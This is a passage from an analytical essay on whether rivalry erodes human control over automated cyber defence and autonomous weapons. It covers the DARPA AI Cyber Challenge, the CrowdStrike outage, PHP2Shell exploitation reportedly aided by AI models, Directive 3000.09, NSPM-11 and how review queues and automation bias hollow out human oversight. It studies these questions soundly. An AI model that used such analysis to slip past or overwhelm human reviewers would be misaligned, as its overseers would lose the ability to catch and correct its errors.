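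Reversibility, too, only partly explains which decisions defenders hand to machines. A bank can put its website back online in minutes, but people normally decide whether to take it down, because each hour offline is so expensive.

### A contest without people

People still control fixes, even though software can now write them. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Each team entered an AI system that searched real open-source programs for flaws, many of them planted by the organisers, and tried to prove the flaws existed and repair them. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm that won $3 million for second place. Team Atlanta, which included engineers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize.

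*Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, reports that AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 in 63 challenges. DARPA gives these results as 86 and 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 is 68 per cent of all 63 and 80 per cent of the 54 found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws rather than 63, which lowers the two results to 77 and 61 per cent.

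The systems took an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw, and each successful task cost about $152. Verizon's figure of 43 days is nearly 1,400 times as long, so even software that wrote fixes instantly would hardly shorten the typical wait. Such software could help much more when attackers are using a flaw that has no fix yet.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 patches for these, all for Java programs and none for the six flaws in C programs. The organisers reported the flaws to the programs' maintainers, so the systems acted on their own only within the contest. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis, finds that the teams made technical advances but that limitations remain. AI has improved a great deal since the final, so the same systems would probably do better with today's models.

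The contest is good evidence of what software can do alone, but it doesn't show that rivalry leads people to hand over decisions, because the organisers banned human help before the teams began competing.

### The CrowdStrike update

The worst known failure of automatic updating, which involved CrowdStrike's Falcon software, shows why organisations hesitate. Falcon runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but these files went to everyone at once because late protection may be useless.

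On July 19, 2024, a faulty file made CrowdStrike's Falcon security software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. Falcon tried to read memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because the checker also had a bug. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

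Withdrawing the file did not fix many of the crashed machines, because they could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. When deciding what to delegate, people can easily overlook that an action is reversible only if the system that has to reverse it still works.

CrowdStrike then added checks, began releasing such files in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of those 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. Microsoft began requiring security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. It also started work on letting their products run outside the core of Windows, so that a fault would do less harm.

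As with the Patriot, an accident led people to take back some control, but much less of it. Customers gained a say in the timing, but nobody went back to approving each file on each machine. The staged release also leaves most machines without the new protection while the first group tests it. CrowdStrike had hurried because attackers change their methods quickly, so competition in a broad sense contributed to the failure. There is no sign that it mattered whether those attackers were CrowdStrike's equals.

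### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 attackers and defenders raced, in public and on an enormous scale, over two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026 Calif, a security firm, used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could seize control of servers, according to Pearlman's (2026) newsletter *PHP2Shell*. The pair of flaws soon became known by that name.

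PHP's maintainers and the biggest web hosts prepared in secret for about ten weeks. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The day before its release, identifying numbers for the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its own working attack. The PHP Foundation released the fix on October 21.

Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, days before patches were available, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the 45 minutes after the announcement and millions by the next day, but almost none seemed to work. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said planners had expected "a much faster track of the attackers", according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than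 expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

The first well-documented successful attack came on October 24, against decoy servers set up by a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. He warned that the servers' configuration made the attack easier. By October 26, attempts were increasing but mass exploitation had not begun, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One large security firm withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

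Later findings were more serious, though still limited. On October 26, the Israeli security firm Dream said an attacker had taken over 25 servers in four countries, including three in an environment affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attacker as suspected of links to China. The same day, CISA added both flaws to its list of those in use by attackers. It named no victims, but it gave agencies until October 29 to fix the flaws, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*.

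Jones (2026) noted in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that security experts were facing scrutiny because the threats they had warned of were slow to appear. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether they had overreacted.

#### What people and software decided

CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company, which sells a firewall for websites, had a blocking rule running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. Firewalls with the rule rejected suspicious requests without human approval, though a site's owner could switch the rule off if it caused trouble. People decided when to publish the fix, when to install it on important servers and whether to take services offline, as Japanese banks and airlines did with some of theirs.

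Blocking gave defenders more time for those slower decisions. In the earlier scoring example, a side that kept human approval scored *x* if its rival dropped it. A firewall rule raises *x* because a site is less exposed while it spends another day testing the fix. Delegating a step that is easy to undo can therefore make it less urgent to delegate a riskier one.

People may not always have enough time. Whittaker credits the secret preparation, but also says that the flaws were hard to exploit and that defenders were lucky. A researcher at the start-up Tolmo said that his team built a working attack in less than a day. If criminals had done the same with an easier flaw, millions of servers might have been compromised while their owners were still testing. Many servers remained unfixed at the end of October, so attackers may have more success later.

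The emergency also shows that the time to a flaw's first use can be a poor measure of how dangerous the flaw is. Attackers tried these flaws before the fix was public, but the first well-documented success came three days after its release. A defender who dropped testing because of the first attempts would have gained little protection and risked a failure like CrowdStrike's.

### Equal models and unequal opponents

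The PHP attackers and defenders had access to similar AI. Calif had used an OpenAI model to find the flaws. The Hacker News reports that Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the infrastructure behind the 25-server attack, along with an attack tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of almost 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. These findings suggest that the attacker used common AI models, but they don't show how much the models contributed.

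Attackers and defenders are unevenly matched even when they use the same models, because a defender has to protect every machine and an attacker needs only one that is vulnerable. Nearly all of the millions of attempts against PHP failed with almost no harm to the attacker, but a company whose fixes failed that often would destroy its own network. Attackers can therefore take people out of decisions earlier than defenders can.

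Mutual restraint, another part of the argument about parity, barely applies to cyber defence. Two armies might each keep an officer in the loop if each trusted the other to do so. But a criminal attacking a hospital has no reason to require human approval just because the hospital does. The hospital therefore only has to compare the damage from waiting for approval with the damage from automated errors.

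The quality of the AI often makes little difference to that comparison. Suppose one attacker's model takes an hour to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack, and another's takes four. A defender who takes three days to install the fix will be too late against both. The difference would matter to a defender who could install fixes in two hours, so close matches may become more important as defenders automate. Such differences in speed already matter to high-frequency traders, and they came to matter after people had stopped making the individual decisions.

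#### Giving defenders a lead

AI companies can try to break parity by giving defenders better models first. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic says, in descriptions cited by The Cipher Brief, that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Fable is generally available with strong safeguards against misuse, and cyber security organisations can apply for Mythos.

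If parity between attackers and defenders creates pressure to remove people from decisions, a lead for defenders should relieve it. Defenders who find a flaw first can prepare a fix at human speed, as PHP's maintainers did for ten weeks. Their lead came from finding the flaws first and keeping them secret, so it does not prove that restricting a model works.

A lead over attackers can also increase the pressure to automate. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude had identified more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Suppose a group of maintainers receives 500 reports and can handle five a week. If attackers' models catch up in six months, the maintainers will have handled 130 reports and still have 370 left. They can deal with the rest in time only by letting software do more of the checking and repair. PHP's maintainers face a version of this problem. Whittaker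 mentions that they are receiving more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same.

Defenders' lead over attackers also shrinks once a fix is public, because attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. Organisations that received no early warning then have to install the fix quickly, whichever model the discoverers used. Restricted access may therefore give the people who write fixes more time but leave those who install them with less, because so many fixes arrive together.

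A proper test would compare organisations that received a restricted model with similar ones that didn't, and check how much each let software repair or install without approval. It would have to account for companies with early access often being large and already highly automated. There is a good argument that a lead in finding flaws makes defenders delegate repairs to software sooner, but without such a test there is little evidence that it has done so.

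### Is delegation easier to accept in cyber defence?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that failures of autonomous software do less harm in cyber operations than in air strikes. They compromise networks rather than destroy buildings, and they put fewer lives directly at risk. The article calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from wide ones. Under such rules, software that repairs a flaw in an isolated system would have more freedom than software that chooses people to kill.

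The author also thinks that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, and that human review can make defenders lose. When reviewers can't properly check the AI's work, their approval causes delay without improving safety. The author concedes that human review still catches some mistakes and that people should keep making most defence decisions.

The distinction between reversible and irreversible actions is sound, and organisations largely divide defensive decisions along that line. The claim about losing is weaker and rests heavily on the Zero Day Clock, which the article projects will reach one hour in 2026 and one minute by 2028. As the PHP attacks showed, early use of a flaw doesn't mean widespread success. Verizon's figures also suggest that removing a reviewer would not fix the causes of delay at many organisations. And if adversaries really are pulling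 ahead, the pressure comes from falling behind rather than from being evenly matched.

Errors in cyber defence can also spread more widely than errors with most weapons. An officer who wrongly approves one missile can shoot down one aircraft, but one faulty CrowdStrike file crashed 8.5 million machines, some of them in hospitals. The average mistake may do less harm than in war, but the worst could do a great deal. That is a strong reason to limit how many machines an automatic decision can affect at once, even when each change is easy to undo.

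"Cyber" covers attacks as well as defence. Isolating a laptop on one's own network mainly affects the defender. Software that strikes back at a suspected attacker might hit a computer the attacker had hijacked, perhaps one belonging to a hospital in a third country. The owner could restore the computer, but the government that let the software strike could not take back the attack.

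## Whether rules requiring human control have survived

Cyber defenders could hand decisions to software partly because few rules prevented it. The United States has had a written rule on autonomy in weapons since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Whether that rule has survived depends on what it originally required, which was less than many officials and journalists assume.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

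The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. This design standard doesn't specify when the judgment happens. An officer might decide that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, then launch a weapon that picks one of them by itself. The officer has judged the area, the timing and the kind of target, which may satisfy the directive even though nobody approved an attack on that particular ship.

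The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop". The term "appropriate levels" has also lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

Other requirements are more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Its controls must show operators what it is doing and how to turn its functions on and off. The armed services must test how it performs against enemies who adapt. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them.

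#### The built-in exceptions

Some autonomous weapons don't need those senior approvals. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast, or with too many missiles or drones, for people to respond to each threat individually. The exempt weapons may target only equipment, not people.

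The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn said in Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approvals for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need".

An exempt weapon must still meet the human-judgment standard, and a person must still be able to stop it. But the exemption applies in the same situations where, according to the argument about evenly matched rivals, the pressure to expand autonomy should be greatest. The directive lets a navy switch a ship's guns to automatic during a mass attack, so it could remain in force throughout a war while restraining very little.

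For example, suppose the services propose ten autonomous weapons in one year. Two are for close defence against mass attacks, and the other eight need senior approval. If cheap drones then make mass attacks common, eight of the next ten proposals might be for close defence, and only two would need approval. The share that senior officials review would fall from 80 per cent to 20 per cent without anyone changing the rule's text.

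How officials apply the directive's definitions can also change its effect. Just Security raised the unclear case of a swarm that hunts down tanks after they have scattered. If officials decide that the operator selected those tanks, the swarm counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the directive restrains anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon when DefenseScoop asked about the senior reviews (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

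Congress has made it harder to use waivers under the directive quietly. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes an enacted provision on notifying Congress of these waivers. The provision also adds legal reviews to an earlier law on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems kept the central phrase about human judgment. According to CNAS (2023), changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats had made it a centrepiece of their position at the United Nations. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the official reasons for the revision were advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. The reference to the security environment could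 mean rivals.

### Washington in 2026

The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy on January 9 that aimed for American military "dominance" in AI. Volpi Hiebert notes that under the strategy, the military would use AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

The human-judgment requirement probably survived the strategy, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the strategy had "apparently removed" it. In June President Trump ordered the department to update the directive, a Pentagon official cited the directive as current policy, and Liang's account that summer treated the requirement as established. The strategy could still weaken the requirement in practice by changing what officials consider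 an appropriate level of judgment.

#### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can also require human control through the conditions they attach to their models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

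The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's models aren't reliable enough to power them. This part of his objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

On February 27 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with a wide range of military contractors, and reached a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's national security chief said its models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute therefore changed who may set limits on the models' use, but no weapon is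 known to have gained permission to fire without human approval as a result.

An even match may have mattered here, though between suppliers rather than armies. A customer can reject one company's conditions more easily if another company's model is about as good. Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher quoted by Volpi Hiebert, feared that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line would start a race to the bottom. The speed of the OpenAI deal supports his concern. But Claude can't have been easy to replace, since the Pentagon allowed six months to remove it from its systems, and American forces reportedly used it in operations in Iran hours after the designation.

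#### The order to update the directive

Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on June 5. In the text, the White House accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also aims to keep America's "technical overmatch", or clear superiority, and blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption.

The memorandum mentions human oversight only in that accusation against competitors. It does require controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor an AI system and take corrective action. A person on the loop would meet this requirement, but another piece of software might too.

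Its other provisions affect human control less directly. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum rescinds NSM-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains.

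NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS. More than ten years passed between the first version and the 2023 revision. The annual reviews will give people a regular chance to argue for a looser or tighter rule.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried that a rushed update would weaken testing. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians. An allied government might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Here a capable enemy is a reason for more control, which reverses the usual argument about rivals.

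In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. If Congress and the public believe the official, they may see a future weapon without a human in the loop and wrongly conclude that the rule has changed, even though the weapon complies with the old text.

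Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy would be outdated within six months and that the discussion had to include what adversaries were doing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law.

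#### The Senate bill

On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2027 that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment", currently a department policy, a legal requirement. Senator Mark Kelly contributed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes an explanation that Congress was responding to concern among the public and allies.

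Liang lists what the draft would require of these weapons:

- Human operators can supervise them and intervene or end an attack.
- Fail-safe mechanisms allow people to take manual control.
- Operators receive adequate monitoring data.
- The weapons keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

The draft would also make the existing senior reviews law, and create a record of failures and near misses.

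On a strict reading, the requirement for intervention would be tougher than the directive. A drone with no radio link, like the later versions of Russia's V2U, can't receive an order to stop. Lawyers might argue that a timer or a geographical limit counts as a way to end an attack, so the requirement's effect would depend on how officials applied the law.

The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Its plan relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department had asked Congress to cut by two-thirds. A House committee's version, approved on June 5, would require the Pentagon to update its directive but leave more of the detail to the department. In his July account, Liang said it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate rules.

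#### The targeting doctrine and the missed deadline

Later in June, Western media reported on an internal revision of American targeting doctrine. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) ("Pentagon allows AI a greater role in future target selection") relayed the story. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in how American weapons are perceived, so its account should be read with some caution.

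By that account, the current rule that people initiate actions remains in place, but the doctrine raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The reasons given were that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI might require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to years of study and lessons from many situations.

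The 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on September 3, but in early December there seemed to be no public sign of a new version. The department may have been late or have issued the update without publishing it. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due at the same time, so some of the changes could stay secret. For now, the 2023 text is the best public evidence of the rule.

#### The new command

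On September 30 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, the new headquarters for the military's drone forces. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) attributes the decision to a weapons-buying system that wasn't keeping up with technology. The memo obtained by Vincent also includes the aim of "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheaper ones.

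Hegseth named the planning project after the Battle of Agincourt, where an English army with longbows beat a larger French one in 1415. The comparison therefore has little to do with evenly matched opponents.

Creating the command requires a law, but the memo says that Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. Once the command exists, it will have a reason to ask for waivers and wider exemptions, because its purpose is to field drones quickly.

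### Britain's looser rule

Britain's written policy also does not require a person to approve every strike. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The Cove, a professional website for the Australian Army, describes three policy formulas used by Australia's military partners, including the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

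*Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (Semafor, June 2026) cites a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering whether to drop requirements that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor adds that other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

The requirement in that report is stricter than the 2022 policy. If setting limits beforehand counts as human involvement, Britain could keep the policy and still field a drone that picks its own target inside a marked area. It would only have to decide that this level of involvement suited the context.

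The official's argument is about adversaries' scruples, so it would apply equally to a much weaker enemy. The official also assumes a side without scruples gains an advantage by removing the human. Ukrainian crews faced a dangerous enemy but kept their gun turrets under human control because the automatic mode performed worse.

### What governments have promised one another

The international commitments on military AI discussed here are not binding treaties. Support has changed over the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, including the United States but not China. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed *Pathways to Action*, and China, Russia, Israel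 and the United States were among those that did not.

The 2026 document was meant to put ideas from the earlier summits into practice, and it drew on recommendations from a commission of experts. Some governments may have found general principles easier to accept than practical steps. The American reversal also followed a change of president, which seems a simpler explanation than any change in how closely China's military AI matched America's.

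#### The United Nations talks

The main effort to write binding rules is taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a new agreement.

In September 2025, 42 countries said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the talks' draft, known as the rolling text. The talks' three-year mandate ended in September 2026, which left the decision on what to do with the text to a review conference in November. Before the conference, Russia and the United States seemed likely to oppose talks on binding limits.

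American diplomats defend the flexible standard in the Pentagon's directive. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets that standard as requiring commanders and operators to be able to understand a weapon, intervene in its operation and override it. That reading is stricter than the text supports, because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons without an override.

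Russia has been more direct. In May 2023 one of its diplomats acknowledged that many delegations put human control first but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". The first good evidence that Russian drones were choosing targets came more than two years later, so Russia had never accepted a rule that the war in Ukraine could then have weakened.

Volpi Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for some kind of ban. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expect of them.

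If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a ban would cover almost no weapons. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would probably count as acceptable, since people chose the area it searched. China could therefore support such a ban and keep developing nearly any weapon it wanted.

#### American and Chinese statements on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was political, had no means of inspection, and did not cover decisions about conventional weapons.

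The statement shows that two great powers can agree on a narrow rule requiring human control while competing over AI. It is weaker evidence that either gave anything up, because there was no sign that the United States or China wanted a machine to make that decision.

### Which rules changed, and the reasons officials gave

The record looks different depending on whether one counts repealed rules or includes those whose meaning has shifted:

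| Outcome | Rule | Reasons given publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed | NSM-25, Biden's 2024 memorandum | Rivals' use of AI, bureaucracy |
| Overridden | Anthropic's limits on military use | The Pentagon's right to any lawful use |
| Loosened | Directive 3000.09's list of exemptions, in 2023 | Technology, reorganisation, security environment |
| Reinterpreted | The directive, when an official claimed it keeps a human in the loop | Reassurance about oversight |
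| Kept, under review | The directive's human-judgment standard | Rivals, overmatch |
| Kept, change foreseen | Human initiation in American targeting | Speed of war, rivals' success with AI |
| Kept, under review | Human choice of targets in Britain | Rivals' indifference to human control |
| Strengthened | Notification of waivers to Congress | Oversight |
| Stronger if enacted | Human judgment in the Senate draft | Public and allied concern |

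The reasons in the table repeatedly refer to rivals, but none is that rivals' AI is about as good as one's own. The targeting doctrine comes closest, since an adversary that succeeds with AI may be catching up. Cost appears in the plans for the new command. Semafor mentions jamming to explain why drones in Ukraine choose their own targets, but none of the American or British officials quoted here cited jamming to justify changing a rule.

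These reasons fit the claim that competition puts pressure on human control, but they give little support to the claim that the pressure is greater when opponents are evenly matched. NSPM-11's stated goal in loosening restrictions is a large lead, yet the parity argument implies that a side with a large lead should find restrictions easier to keep. Fear that the lead was shrinking may have motivated NSPM-11, in which case closeness would matter, but the text doesn't mention such a fear.

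The reasons officials give in public are also imperfect evidence of their motives. An official who wants fewer restrictions for convenience or to save money has good reason to mention China, because senators will find that more persuasive. Internal records of which waivers commanders requested, and why, would be much better evidence.

### Why nuclear launch may be different

The rule requiring human control over nuclear launch has more written support than most of the others. The Senate draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would let officials judge how much human involvement other weapons need. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

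The costs of acting too soon and too late help to explain the difference. In the earlier cyber example, acting at once was better when the chance that an alarm was genuine exceeded *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the damage from acting on a false alarm and *L* is the extra damage from waiting during a real attack. Here are some invented figures for three decisions:

| Decision | *C* | *L* | Act at once if the chance of a real attack is above |
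|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot at a missile heading for a base | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Launch nuclear weapons, with a secure force in reserve | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Launch nuclear weapons that an attack would destroy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it loses little by waiting for a person to decide. A crew defending a base may have only minutes before an incoming missile lands. Air defence also involves many decisions in a single battle, while a country may make only one nuclear launch decision in its history, so automating that decision would save very little time overall.

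Leaders also have selfish reasons to keep the launch decision. A president or party leader who delegated it would give up a great deal of power and might face a launch that nobody ordered. Each side also benefits if its rival keeps a person in charge, since a rival's false alarm could destroy them both. A government can therefore want this rule for itself even if it distrusts the other side, but it has much less reason to want a rule that slows its air defences.

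The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces for much of the Cold War, and both kept people in the launch decision, so parity does not always weaken human control. But they were equal in weapons rather than AI, and having forces that could survive a first strike probably mattered more than equality.

A nuclear power that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike is in a more dangerous position, because that fear can push it towards automation. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could detect signs of a nuclear attack and help to order retaliation if the leadership was dead. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the final step.

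The written American rule has also become less secure. Guidance issued with NSM-25 prohibited agencies from removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", and contains no public replacement for that prohibition. However, Congress had separately declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

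Most of these promises cover the decision to launch but omit much of what leads up to it. The Senate draft omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A ban on AI launch decisions also does not clearly prevent the use of software to warn a president that an attack has begun. If that software calculated a 99 per cent probability of an attack, the president might feel bound to act, although waiting would still be better on the second row's figures.

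## Whether human review still works at high speed

A rule that a person must approve each strike can stay in force after approval has become a formality. An officer controls a strike only if she can stop it and has some way of noticing that she should.

For any such review, outsiders can ask whether the reviewer had enough time to examine the target, whether she could check it against information that didn't come from the system that recommended it, and whether reviewers ever reject a recommended target.

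If software is wrong in 5 per cent of its recommendations and reviewers refuse only one in 1,000, they are missing at least 49 of every 50 mistakes. But if nobody knows how often the software is wrong, a low refusal rate might only mean that the software is very good. An army could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting targets it knows to be wrong, much as airports test their baggage screeners with images of weapons.

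One user of Israel's Lavender system recalled spending 20 seconds on each target. According to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reviewers used those seconds only to check that the target was male, so they would have lacked the information to judge a target as well as the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that early reports of reviewers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before any reviewer saw a target.

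### When targets arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose software recommends a target every 20 seconds and a reviewer needs 60 seconds to check one. Three reviewers can check three targets a minute, which is how many arrive. Then, for ten minutes, a target arrives every 15 seconds. The reviewers receive 40 and check 30, so ten are left waiting. When the pace returns to normal, the backlog stays at ten because the reviewers have no spare time, and each new target waits 3 minutes and 20 seconds before anyone starts checking it.

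The army can clear the backlog only by adding people, slowing down or checking less:

| Response | Targets arriving per minute | Targets checked per minute | Backlog ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Add a fourth reviewer | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Slow the software to one target every 30 seconds | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cut each check to 45 seconds | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Reviewers will probably shorten their checks, because they can do so without asking for more staff or telling a commander to wait. Shortened checks are also hard to detect afterwards, because the records still contain one approval per target.

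Real targets arrive at uneven intervals. In a standard queueing model, where both the gaps between targets and the checking times vary at random, the line for three reviewers keeps growing even without a surge. A fourth reviewer brings the average wait to about 31 seconds, and a fifth to about 7. But each of the five would be idle 40 per cent of the time, which an army short of staff would find hard to justify.

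Once human review is the slowest step, faster software speeds up the whole process very little, as Amdahl's law implies, and it lengthens the queue of decisions waiting for review. The problem can also arise outside war. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of AI agents can fail.

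A backlog in human review matters more when the decisions are urgent. A strike on a warehouse can be delayed an hour, but an incoming missile has to be intercepted before it hits.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

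Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants played ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and judged whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct.

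People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more and 16 per cent among those who knew most. People with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most, though the differences are modest.

Participants also did hardly better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by following an adviser, so the study is weak evidence about trained officers.

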